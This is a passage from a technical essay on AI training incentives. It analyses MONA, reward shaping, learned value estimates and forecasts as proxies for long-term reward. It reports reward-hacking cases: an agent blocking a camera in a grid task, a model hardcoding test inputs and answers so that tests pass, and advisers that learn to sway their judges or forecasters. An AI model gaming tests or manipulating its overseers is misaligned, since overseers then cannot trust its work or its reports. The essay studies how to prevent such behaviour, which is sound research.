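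A supervisor who imagines finishing the launch herself will reject any plan that she couldn't carry out. That is very safe but wastes much of what a capable adviser could contribute. Predicting how useful the plan will be if the adviser carries it out is less restrictive, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have devised or executed. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second approach to be the right choice in many cases.

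If someone else makes the prediction, plans can be more ambitious, but the supervisor may no longer know why a plan scores well. For example, traders in a prediction market could foresee the effect of a trick and raise the price without telling her.

If the supervisor runs the simulated launch herself, the adviser can gain by nudging her towards completing a trick that she doesn't recognise. Hacking reappeared in a version of the loan task where an untrained copy of the model made the final decision and its result set the approval. If the adviser runs the simulated launch, its incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it can't learn to exploit anything in the real market that the simulator lacks. With the actual profit and the usual calculations, MONA becomes identical to ordinary reinforcement learning.

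A value estimate's position on the scale depends on whose launches the developers used to fit it. An estimate fitted to launches run by human managers predicts what would happen if such managers took over, so it belongs near the supervisor's own run of the launch. The approval in Camera Dropbox was of this type, with a perfectly behaved policy in place of the managers. An estimate fitted to the adviser's own launches belongs near the bottom of the table. Lindner and Filan agreed that approval based on the actual future reward could amount to ordinary reinforcement learning, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if its approval perfectly estimates the future reward that policy would receive.

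Proxies that arrive before the real profit can range from the safest end of this scale nearly to the least safe. For example, a supervisor's forecast and a simulated profit may both be ready on the day of the recommendation, but the simulated profit gives the adviser far more reason to learn how to manipulate what happens in later months.

A little outcome dependence may be desirable. Discussing a system that books restaurants, Shah recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click, because this seemed safe and would prevent silly errors. The manufacturer's supervisor could likewise check that a new price had appeared on the website before rating the change. If she waited to see how customers responded, her rating would depend on the events that MONA is supposed to exclude.

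Apart from the loan experiment, only reasoning supports the order of the six methods. Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to test the scale in a realistic setting.

### Heath's experiments with learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a first attempt, on the same small grid, to replace the exact approval with a learned one, since a real overseer has no perfectly behaved policy from which to calculate approval. One simple statistical model estimated how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to belong to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

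| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

Heath took the figures for ordinary training and exact approval from data that the original team had released, and did not repeat the training. The figures confirm what the team reported but are not an independent replication.

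The result for learned approval offers little reassurance because the system had so little training. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, at most about 0.3% of the million in the original experiment. If a step is one move on the grid, 1,536 steps amount to roughly 30 full-length attempts, compared with about 20,000 in the original. The system managed the intended task in about one attempt in eight and hardly ever did anything useful in the others. Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes is harder than pushing in one, so a system that can't yet do the easier task reliably probably hasn't mastered the harder one, regardless of which behavior its approval rewards.

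A policy that moved at random would probably also show little or no hacking. Any test of the approval's safety would require training the system until it was competent, or at least comparing it with ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If ordinary training hadn't produced hacking by then either, the 0% would not be evidence that the approval was safe. Heath acknowledges that the absence of hacking may partly reflect poor performance, and that longer training could bring either competence or hacking. Most of the configurations were also run only once.

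Even in a longer experiment of this design, somebody would have to identify examples of hacking before a statistical model could learn to predict it. That is easy when the trick is to put a box in front of a camera. But MONA is attractive mainly because it should work when the overseer doesn't know what the trick looks like, and an approval model that needs examples loses part of this advantage.

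### Limits of MONA

MONA does not prevent single-step hacking. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that listed each test's input alongside the expected answer, which passed every test without solving the problem. The researchers could see this, and the penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do it. Their case for MONA depends on single-step hacks usually being this easy to find and fix. A persuasive but misleading launch plan would be harder to deal with, because no check as simple as a character count would reveal it.

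The size of a step matters for the same reason. If one step covered the whole 24-month launch, MONA would have no later steps to exclude, and the adviser could fit the reporting system and the surplus stock into a single plan. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making a step no larger than the judge can evaluate accurately. Lindner adds that the system should not be able to cause a catastrophe, or set up something irreversible, within one step. For a research assistant, this might mean reviewing its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

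The loss in performance is hard to estimate. MONA will almost always get less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. In the programming task, MONA got less reward but wrote better code, and the researchers knew this only because they had set aside some good tests. The manufacturer has no comparable check until month 24. Until then, it would see an adviser with worse scores and have to decide whether to trust it.

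Process-based supervision is likely to reduce performance where the best strategies look wrong to the judge. The paper's example is AlphaGo's move 37, but Filan, who follows computer Go, thought it a poor one. Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it, so training on top players' approval might have rewarded it. He thought some opening moves by AlphaGo's successors were better examples, because people may need to look ten moves ahead to understand them. He proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed its teacher. This would show how much performance is lost much better than the present experiments do.

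Lindner is fairly optimistic because he often recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of himself. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems. They thought developers could still detect reward hacking and correct it before it caused serious harm.

A MONA-trained system is also not guaranteed to avoid multi-step hacks. One reason is that a system with a short horizon can happen to choose the same path as one with a long horizon. In an example from the MONA paper, a system chooses between an upper path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100, which total 91, and a lower path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100, which total −91. A system that looks one step ahead takes the upper path because 1 is more than −1. A system that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path because 9 is more than −9. A system that looks all three steps ahead takes the upper path,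 as the one-step system does. A hack could lie on such a path too, if its first step also looked best to the supervisor.

The other reason is that a system may have goals that don't match its rewards. It might work out that an action now would commit its later versions to serving those goals. MONA gives it no incentive to take that action, but a judge who doesn't recognise the action's purpose will not train the tendency away.

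## Learned value estimates as proxies

A value estimate's effect on the adviser depends on both whose launches the developers used to fit it and how they use it in training. If they reward the adviser for changes in the estimate on top of the real profit, the estimate's errors cancel. If they instead reward it for the sum of the monthly estimates, the adviser can learn the worst available policy even when the estimate is perfect.

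### Learning an estimate from later estimates

Developers could fit the estimate by waiting until month 24 and comparing it with the profit. Temporal-difference learning gets round some of the waiting by comparing each estimate with the next one. Let V(s) be the estimate in situation s. Over the next month the firm receives a reward r and ends up in situation s′. The sum r + γV(s′) is then a newer estimate of the same quantity, with one month of real events in it. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error:

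δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Training closes a fraction α of this gap, where α is the learning rate:

new V(s) = V(s) + αδ

Suppose the estimate is $0.40 million now and $0.70 million next month, the firm has earned nothing yet, and the developers don't discount, so γ is 1. The error is 0 + 0.70 − 0.40 = $0.30 million. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.30 = $0.43 million. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) presents a version of this rule, for estimates of the value of actions, as a weighted average. Here, 90% of the old figure plus 10% of the newer one also gives $0.43 million.

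The estimate went up by $30,000 although the firm had not sold anything. Real outcomes enter the error only through r, and for the manufacturer r stays at zero until the accounts arrive in month 24. Nothing remains to earn after that, so training sets the estimate for the end of the launch to zero. The last error is therefore the actual profit minus the month-23 estimate. On the next launch, the month-22 estimate moves toward the corrected month-23 estimate, and each later launch carries the correction back another month. If the firm ran one launch at a time and updated each estimate once per launch, a surprising profit would take 24 launches to affect the estimate for month 0. Developers can speed this up by replaying the records of finished launches.

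No launch finishes during the first two years, so training can only correct the judge's estimates against one another. If they all start at $5 million, every error is zero and they all stay at $5 million, whatever the products are worth. The collapse argument describes this period well.

It describes later years less well. Grześ notes that this kind of learning reaches the correct values from any starting point if the learning rate falls in a suitable way. A supervisor's opinion has no such guarantee. But the guarantee applies to a table with a separate entry for each action in each situation, and it assumes that the system keeps trying all of them. A real adviser would never try most of the possible plans, and it would need a neural network, which estimates the value of an unfamiliar launch from launches that seem similar.

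### Cutting the return short

Developers who can't wait for a whole launch can add up the real rewards for n steps and let the estimate stand for the rest:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

If V(sₙ) is too high by some amount, the return is too high by γⁿ times that amount. Suppose V(sₙ) is $1 million too high. With a monthly γ of 0.99, the return is $970,000 too high if the cut-off is at month 3, and $886,000 too high if it is at month 12. With a γ of 0.9, the figures are $729,000 and $282,000.

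The lower γ shrinks the error in an estimate and the correct part in the same proportion, so it doesn't correct estimates that rank plans in the wrong order. If two plans earn equal amounts in the first three months, the plan with the higher estimate at month 3 scores higher under either discount factor, even if it is the worse plan.

Moving the cut-off later is more useful when real rewards arrive along the way. For a firm that sells subscriptions, the sum at month 12 includes a year of income. For the manufacturer, the sum at any cut-off before month 24 contains only the estimate. Waiting still helps the manufacturer, because an estimate made in month 12 can take account of a year of sales, but the adviser's whole reward remains a prediction.

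Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA with the same structure. Training adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, then adds the overseer's approval in place of V. The fixed cut-off removes distant rewards from the sum, whereas discounting leaves them with a small influence. They admit that the separation isn't perfect when the horizon is longer than one step, because training for month 2 changes what the adviser will do in month 2, which affects the return credited to month 1. They expect this effect to be more benign than optimising directly for distant rewards, but they say it is hard to predict.

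With a learned estimate, a cut-off at month 3 may not confine the adviser's incentives to three months. Suppose the developers fit V to the adviser's own past launches, and the launches that used the generous reporting system ended with higher recorded profits. V will then be higher in month 3 for any firm that has installed the system, and the adviser will almost immediately receive credit for installing it. An overseer's approval would create the same incentive only if she expected the system to raise profits and counted that in its favour.

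### Adding the estimate to the real reward

Developers can also keep the real reward and use the estimate to provide extra rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. This can go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm studied a program that steered a bicycle and earned a reward for moving closer to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts that the program learned to circle the goal without ever finishing, because it earned a reward each time it approached and received no penalty for moving away.

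Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each situation. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ is 1, the reward for approaching a goal equals the penalty for moving away, so riding in circles earns no net reward. A value estimate is a natural choice of potential because the adviser then gains credit whenever the launch's prospects improve and loses it when they worsen.

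To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards over a task of N steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every potential except the first and the last, which leaves

shaped return = real return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The adviser can't affect Φ(s₀), since it describes the situation before the first action. If developers set the potential at the end of the task to zero, shaping lowers every policy's return by Φ(s₀), so the policy with the highest real return also has the highest shaped return.

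Suppose a three-stage launch earns $3 million in profit at the end. The estimates are $2.0 million at the start, $2.5 million after the first stage and $1.8 million after the second. With γ at 1, the adviser receives 0.5 for the first stage, −0.7 for the second and 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 for the third. The total is 1.0, the real profit minus the starting estimate. If someone had typed 25 instead of 2.5, the adviser would have received 23 for the first stage and −23.2 for the second, but the total would still have been 1.0.

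Setting the final potential to zero is essential. Grześ gives an example in which a system must choose between two endings, one with a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the system prefers the ending with no real reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested cancelling the extra reward for the last step only, but later realised that this just moves the problem one step back, because the situations before the two endings can also have misleading potentials.

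Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common learning methods, a system that receives these extra rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential built into its initial estimates. A bad potential is therefore like a bad first guess. It may slow the adviser's learning a great deal, but real profits can eventually correct it. Premise 3 of the collapse argument, that training selects whatever earns the score even if the belief behind it is wrong, fails here in the long run.

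The protection depends entirely on paying the real reward. Suppose developers stop each launch at month 3, pay out the changes in the estimate and never add the profit. With γ at 1, the adviser's return is

Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The adviser can influence only Φ(s₃), the judge's estimate at the cut-off, so it learns to make that number as high as possible. Following Grześ and setting Φ(s₃) to zero doesn't help, because the return is then −Φ(s₀) for every policy and the adviser has nothing to learn from. Potential-based shaping can speed up training on a real reward but can't supply a missing one.

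An adviser that developers retrain every month faces this problem even if they intend to reward it for the profit later. Most of the launches in its training data (all of them in the first two years) will be unfinished, and their returns so far will consist of changes in the estimate.

### The same estimate as approval and as reward

Theorem C.3 of the MONA paper concerns a judge with perfect foresight. Farquhar and colleagues define ideal approval as the expected value of the situation that follows an action, assuming that the best possible policy takes over from there. With V* for this value, a MONA-trained system picks the action with the highest

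r + V*(s′)

An action's optimal value is the reward for the current step plus the most that the system can expect to receive afterwards, so the action with the highest value is by definition the best. A system that picks this action at every step therefore follows the best long-term policy, even though it looks only one step ahead.

Reward shaping leads to the same conclusion. Subtracting V*(s) from r + V*(s′) doesn't change the ranking of actions, because V*(s) is the same for all of them. The result, r + V*(s′) − V*(s), is the shaped reward with V* as its potential and γ = 1. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, points out that every situation in the shaped problem then has a value of zero. Ideal shaping moves all future consequences into the present step, so a system gains nothing by looking further ahead.

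Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the estimate correctly predicts the reward an ordinary expert would go on to receive, the MONA-trained system does at least as well as that expert, because it can always take the expert's action and chooses a different one only if it scores higher. They call this a one-step improvement on the expert and imitation a "0-step" improvement. An adviser with an exact estimate based on human managers could therefore outperform those managers, although nobody has a perfect estimate.

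Errors in the estimate weaken this guarantee. If every estimate is within $100,000 of the truth, choosing the wrong action can cost up to $200,000, because one action's estimate may be too high and the other's too low. Over 24 monthly steps, the losses could reach $4.8 million.

The result is far worse if training treats the same estimate as a reward and adds it up over a long horizon. Marklund and colleagues show this with an example that has three situations. They call them the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, and for the manufacturer they could be development, a market trial and a sale:

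- Development brings a reward of 0. If the adviser tries to move on, it succeeds with a probability of 1 in 50 each month.
- The trial brings a reward of −1. The adviser can move on to the sale or stay in the trial.
- The sale brings a reward of 20, and the firm then returns to development.

An adviser that always tries to move on spends an average of 50 months in development, one in the trial and one in the sale. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 52 months, or about 0.37 a month. An adviser that stays in the trial earns −1 a month, which is the worst possible average.

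Now suppose the developers want to encourage progress, so they give the trial a reward of 1 instead of −1. This is only a twentieth of the reward for the sale. But staying in the trial earns 1 a month, while moving on earns 21 every 52 months, or about 0.40 a month, so the adviser learns to keep the firm in the trial forever.

Replacing the reward of 1, which was a rough guess, with the exact value of each situation makes matters worse. Because the firm's activity never ends, Marklund and colleagues measure a situation's value as how much more it will bring than the long-run average. If development has a value of 0, their equations give about 18.27 for the trial and 19.63 for the sale. The table compares three ways of training the adviser with these numbers.

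| Use of the exact estimate | Score for staying in the trial | Score for moving on | What the adviser learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| As approval: this month's reward plus the value of the next situation, used only for one step | −1 + 18.27 = 17.27 | −1 + 19.63 = 18.63 | To move on |
| As a potential: the real reward plus the change in value, averaged over the long run | −1 a month | 0.37 a month | To move on |
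| As a reward: the value of the present situation, averaged over the long run | 18.27 a month | 0.73 a month | To stay in the trial |

The trial has a high value because a sale usually follows it. When developers use the value as a reward, the adviser is rewarded for the expected sale every month it stays in the trial, even if it never makes the sale. When they use the value as a potential, the adviser receives this reward only once, on entering the trial, and staying adds 18.27 − 18.27 = 0.

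In all three rows, the judge's value estimates are exact for every situation, and no result arrives early or late. The collapse argument implies that all three kinds of training are judge-dependent and gives no reason to expect different behaviour from them. Their behaviour differs because of the optimisation horizon and whether training subtracts the value the adviser already had.

Even a small share of value in the reward can cause the problem. In Theorem 1, Marklund and colleagues prove this for rewards that blend the true reward with the value. For any fixed share of value, however small, the adviser will end up with the worst average if the final reward is large enough and the first stage is slow enough. With the numbers above, a blend of 92% true reward and 8% value is enough, because staying in the trial then scores about 0.54 a month and moving on scores about 0.39.

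Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make a task vulnerable. The system must be unable to visit high-reward situations often, and it must be able to stay for long periods in a situation with high value but a poor immediate reward. Both conditions seem common in business. For example, a firm can spend years preparing for a product launch that pays off once. However, the theorem covers only the three-situation example, and they expect their exact definition of a blend to be too restrictive for real settings.

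A manufacturer would also notice a market trial that never ended. A similar concession applies to an imagined AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist asks patients to resist a compulsion for a minute and earns a reward when they succeed. It never moves on to the longer periods that would cure them, because a cured patient brings no further reward. The provider would surely notice this and correct it, but the therapist might then find another intermediate goal to repeat.

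### When people's foresight enters the reward

A reward can also contain value without developers intending it. Chatbots and other systems often learn from a reward model, a network that developers fit to people's choices between two examples of behaviour. Marklund and colleagues analyse a common fitting method that assumes people prefer the example with more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, and an assistant that treats this as a preference for the taste will not look for healthier ice cream.

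Theorem 2 of their paper describes the extreme case, in which people compare two single moves from the same situation and choose according to the value of the situation each move leads to. With enough data, the fitted reward then equals that value plus a constant, so training on it corresponds to the last row of the table. With a 1-in-50 chance of leaving development, any reward above about 1.02 for the sale keeps the adviser in the trial. If people compare longer examples, the fitted reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value.

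There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained programs to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues report that the trained program climbed to the top rung and stayed there, which they attribute to the learned reward giving credit for the progress that the ladder represents. The program could reach that rung easily and stay indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and the rewards.

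The Marklund example gives a second reason not to add up a launch supervisor's ratings. Farquhar and colleagues worry that an adviser could influence her later ratings, but here the problem arises even though nobody influences the judge and she is right about every situation. If the supervisor gives a high rating each month because a profitable sale seems close, and training adds up the ratings, the adviser does best by keeping the sale close without making it. A far-sighted rating avoids this particular problem if training uses it for one step, or if the supervisor rates only the change in the launch's prospects since the last rating.

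Developers could also try to separate reward from value. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a model in which people score an example by the rewards it contains plus the value of the situation in which it ends, which has the same form as an n-step return. Developers can fit both parts to people's choices, then train the system on the reward alone. Marklund and colleagues doubt that the two can be separated perfectly, and their blended rewards show how little value needs to remain in the reward to cause problems.

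### Step scores that come from final answers

Some methods use final results to score each step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie describe the general approach, in which a program starts new attempts from a given step and uses their results to estimate how good the step was. Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, labels the steps of mathematical solutions this way, without human graders.

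Suppose six of eight attempts that continue from the third line of a solution reach the right answer, but only two of eight do so from the fourth. The third line scores 0.75 and the fourth 0.25, which suggests that the fourth line contains a mistake. These scores come only from final answers, without anyone reading either line, so a line with faulty reasoning will score high if most attempts that continue from it still reach the right answer, and a brilliant line will score low if the program can't build on it.

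These scores estimate an action's Q-value, which is the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows. The action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the situation before the action. The advantage equals the average, over what might happen next, of the potential-based shaped reward that uses the value as its potential. Here too, adding up the scores is safe only if the earlier value is subtracted.

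A three-month launch illustrates this. A quick plan earns $3 million in the first month and nothing afterwards. A slow plan earns $2 million in the third month. The quick plan's Q-values are 3, 0 and 0, which add up to 3. The slow plan's are 2, 2 and 2, which add up to 6 because the sum counts the same $2 million three times. An adviser that maximises the sum of the Q-values will choose the slow plan and earn $1 million less.

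If the attempts used to compute the scores always follow the slow plan, the launch is worth $2 million at the start. The quick plan's advantages are then 1 (3 − 2), 0 and 0, and the slow plan's are all 0. The adviser chooses the quick plan, and the difference of 1 equals the extra profit.

Jia and colleagues prove both points in general. Using the exact advantage as the reward for each step leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the advantage comes from a mediocre policy. They also construct a task in which using Q-values as rewards produces a policy that falls short of the best one by at least a third of the highest possible total reward. They conclude that training language models on approximate Q-values as rewards, which they describe as widespread, is theoretically incorrect. But advantages can also fail in practice. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues (2024)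 in which systems trained on an approximate advantage did poorly on several tasks.

Either way, the scores arrive with each step but depend on results. Farquhar and colleagues name Math-Shepherd among the methods that MONA's approval must exclude. Their loan experiment suggests why, since hacking reappeared when an untrained copy of the model made the final decision. In a follow-up, they used an untrained decision-maker to measure how much the original hack depended on co-operation between the two steps. Under ordinary training, the model first learned a hack that needed little co-operation and later a better one that needed more. The earlier kind of hack works on a decision-maker that has never trained with the system, so scores based on such a decision-maker's results will reward it.

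### What statistical equivalence leaves out

Jia and colleagues prove that learning from outcome supervision is statistically no harder than learning from process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. This, their main result, seems to support the view that outcome-based training and process-based supervision are much the same. But they use both terms in the narrower sense common in mathematical problem solving, where the two differ only in whether the reward comes step by step or as a total.

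The method turns total rewards into step rewards. Developers start with launch records that show only the final profit, and fit a reward model whose monthly rewards add up to each launch's profit. They then use the model to fill in the missing monthly rewards and train on the completed records.

The danger is that a reward model's errors could cancel. It could overrate month 1 by $1 million, underrate month 20 by the same amount and still get every recorded total right. Jia and colleagues show that such errors do little harm if launches often pass through the same situations and only the present situation affects what comes next. Suppose many launches reach the same situation in month 12 by different routes and then continue in different ways, so that each first half can occur with many second halves. The totals can all be right only if the errors add up to about the same amount in every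 first half and about the opposite amount in every second half. Such errors will also cancel for a new policy that passes through the same situation.

The remaining error in the reward model's prediction of a policy's total reward is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C/n)

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded launches, and C measures coverage. Coverage compares how often the new policy takes an action in a situation with how often the recorded policy did, and C is the largest such ratio. Suppose the recorded adviser chose between two prices at random every month for 24 months, and the choice didn't affect the next month's situation. A new policy with a fixed price for each month makes each single choice twice as often as the records do, so C is 2. One might have expected the error to depend on how often the records contain the new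 policy's whole sequence of prices, which is only once in about 16.8 million launches.

Because of the power of H in the formula, doubling the number of steps may still require eight times as many records for the same accuracy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that for a chain of n reasoning steps, process supervision needs fewer examples than outcome supervision by a factor of about n/ln(n), since someone with only the final answer has to work out which step went wrong. This factor is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The paper treats the gap as compatible with the equivalence result, which allows for factors of this kind. Outcome supervision can therefore count as "equivalent" in this theory and still need several times as much data, which matters for the manufacturer because it finishes only ten launches a month.

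Experiments have found a practical gap as well. *Let's Verify Step by Step* compared graders trained on labels for each step with graders trained on labels for whole solutions. When each grader chose the best of 500 solutions to a problem, the graders trained on step labels did better at every amount of training data. Jia and colleagues suspect that any such gap comes from the learning algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes.

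None of this establishes whether the two kinds of supervision create the same incentives. In the formal model, both kinds reveal true rewards, the set of candidate reward models contains the correct one, and there is no judge who might be mistaken or persuaded. For a launch, process supervision in this sense would require knowing in month 1 how much that month's recommendation would contribute to the profit, which no supervisor can know.

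The coverage condition also excludes the cases that matter most for reward hacking. If the new adviser recommends the generous reporting system and none of the recorded launches used it, C is infinite and the formula puts no limit on the error. The theorem covers only records that developers collected beforehand, so it doesn't apply to an adviser whose recommendations generate the next round of data. Jia and colleagues leave that case to future work.

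Finally, training in their model maximises the total reward over all H steps under both kinds of supervision. Even if the two produced the same adviser, that adviser would have a 24-month optimisation horizon and the same incentive in month 1 to prepare for a higher score in month 20. The theorem compares two ways of finding out the reward, and in both cases the developers must still wait until month 24 or already have records of launches that ran that long.

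## Forecasts as proxies

A forecast looks more like process-based supervision than any other proxy for the month-24 profit, because the adviser's reward is explicitly someone's opinion. But forecasters differ in how much past results have shaped their opinions, and in whether they will be penalized if they are wrong about this launch.

### Who makes the forecast

The simplest forecaster is the supervisor, who reads the plan and writes down the profit she expects. Unless someone keeps her forecasts and compares them with the accounts two years later, she may never find out how accurate they were.

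In a prediction market, the judge is a group of people who trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. A contract might pay $1 if the launch earns at least $3 million by month 24 and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 70 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at about 70%. Traders who are wrong lose money in month 24, which gives them a reason to research the launch. A salaried supervisor may lack that reason. Some newer designs, self-resolving markets, pay out without anyone checking the event, so the judge is never scored against the actual outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) discusses them for outcomes that nobody can verify and concludes that traders will be truthful only if they have the same beliefs before they receive their private information.

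A statistical index is a formula that turns early measurements, such as three months of sales and repeat orders, into a predicted profit. Analysts fit it to finished launches, so real profits determine its weights. It can't score a plan before launch because it needs some months of actual sales. Its score therefore depends partly on what the recommendation led to, which MONA's approval must exclude.

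A language model can also act as the forecaster. Developers train it on questions whose answers are already known and reward it for accurate probabilities. The events should be more recent than the model's training text, or it could remember the answers instead of predicting them. This is outcome-based training, with forecasts as the actions. But if developers then train the adviser on the model's forecasts, the adviser's reward is a judge's belief. The same project can thus contain both approaches, and the collapse argument applies only to the adviser's training.

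### Scores that reward honesty

Holding forecasters accountable requires scoring them, but some obvious scores encourage exaggeration. One such score counts success as 1 and failure as 0, and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the result. If a forecaster believes the launch has a 70% chance of earning $3 million and reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she claims to be certain of success, it is only 0.3, so she has an incentive to misreport her belief.

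The Brier score removes this temptation by squaring the distance. An honest report of 70% now has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty brings 0.30, and hedging at 50% brings 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes the chance is q and reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper, as the Brier score is, if every other report has a worse expected score.

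Some markets work on the same principle and pay each trader according to how much she improves on the previous price's score. Suppose a trader moves the price from 50% to 70%. If the launch succeeds, the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and she gains 0.16. If it fails, the penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.49 and she loses 0.24. If 70% is the true chance, she expects to gain 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04, which is the square of her 0.2 correction to the price.

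These rules work only on people who care about their average score. If a panel gives a prize only to its best forecaster, a member with little chance of winning may do better by making an extreme forecast in case it comes true. The rules also don't make anyone knowledgeable. A forecaster with no idea about the launch can honestly report 50% and accept a penalty of 0.25 every time.

A good Brier score on 10,000 resolved questions shows that a language model can predict events like those in the questions, but the adviser's plans may be quite unlike those events.

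### Plans that nobody carries out

The firm can't launch the same product first in both Germany and France. If it asks for a forecast of each plan, it will learn only whether the forecast for the plan it carries out was right.

This gap causes trouble in decision markets, which combine a separate prediction market for each option with a rule for choosing between them. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that the markets for rejected options become void, so trades in them cost nothing. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that traders can exploit this. *Carroll Mechanisms* summarises their result as showing that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by getting a worse option chosen.

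Suppose the current prices give the German launch a 75% chance of success and the French launch 50%, and the firm will choose the plan with the higher price. A trader knows that the true chances are 80% and 70%. If she corrects both prices, the firm launches in Germany, so she expects to earn 0.05² = 0.0025 on the German correction and gets nothing for the French one. She does better by correcting the French price and pushing the German price down to 60%. The firm then launches in France, her false German trade is void, and she expects to earn 0.2² = 0.04.

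The known fix, from Chen and colleagues, is to choose partly at random. Every plan gets some chance of selection, and the firm divides a trader's payment for the selected plan by that plan's chance. If the French launch has a 5% chance of selection, payments in its market are 20 times as large. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that the larger payments offset the lower chance of selection on average, so a trader expects the same payment as if every plan had its own market and all the markets resolved. The table gives the trader's expected earnings when the firm follows the higher price either always or 95% of the time.

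| What the trader does | Firm always follows the higher price | Firm follows it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects both prices | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| Corrects France and pushes Germany down to 60% | 0.04 | 0.0025 |

Honest forecasts now pay, but only if the firm follows through on the random choice. One time in 20, it must spend two years on the plan it expects to do worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes this as an inefficiency built into the method. The firm can lower the chance of choosing that plan, but the payments then grow, reaching 1,000 times the normal amount at a chance of 0.1%.

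The method looks unworkable for training an adviser, which may need scores for thousands of proposals. If 1,000 less favoured plans equally shared a 5% chance of selection, payments in each plan's market would be 20,000 times the normal amount, and almost none of those markets would ever resolve.

One way around this, used in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, is to forecast something that can be observed for every plan, whichever one the firm chooses. For example, traders could predict how a panel of customers will rate each launch plan, and the panel could then rate them all. Every market would resolve, so the firm could always choose the plan with the highest forecast. It would still have to find out whether customers' ratings predict profit.

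The records behind a statistical index have a similar gap, although an index cannot manipulate anybody. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants said that teams usually stop experiments early if the effects are very large, whether good or bad, and are especially likely to stop the obviously bad ones. Platforms therefore have more evidence about whether an index is right when it predicts a benefit than when it predicts harm. Evidence about predictions of harm would be more useful for preventing an adviser from learning terrible plans.

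### An adviser that finds the forecaster's mistakes

The adviser devises its plans to earn a high forecast, but even a complete record of past launches would describe plans that people devised for other reasons.

Suppose a language model gives a 90% chance of success to any plan that includes a celebrity endorsement, although such plans succeed only 10% of the time. If one test question in 1,000 concerns such a plan, the mistake adds 0.8² ÷ 1,000 = 0.00064 to the model's average Brier score, too little for anyone testing the model to notice. But an adviser trained on the model's forecasts would learn to put a celebrity in every plan. The mistake would then add 0.64 to the average score on the adviser's plans, making the forecasts nearly useless for judging them, even though the model's accuracy on the original questions had not changed.

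A workshop participant gave a realistic example of what Sigerson and colleagues call "metric gaming". A platform may notice that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60 days, and decide to raise seven-day activity by sending everybody a notification every seven days. Seven-day activity goes up, but it no longer indicates that people like the product. Participants generally agreed that an index works only for experiments of the same class as those used to build it, so an index from notification experiments could be very misleading about changes to a ranking algorithm.

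Language models used as forecasters can also be swayed by wording, because they read what the adviser writes. If two plans propose the same product, price and country, the one worded more confidently may get a higher forecast. Training would then favour confident wording even though it has no effect on sales. A statistical index that uses only sales data is harder to manipulate, although an adviser could still inflate early sales with a discount.

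### Forecasts that change the result

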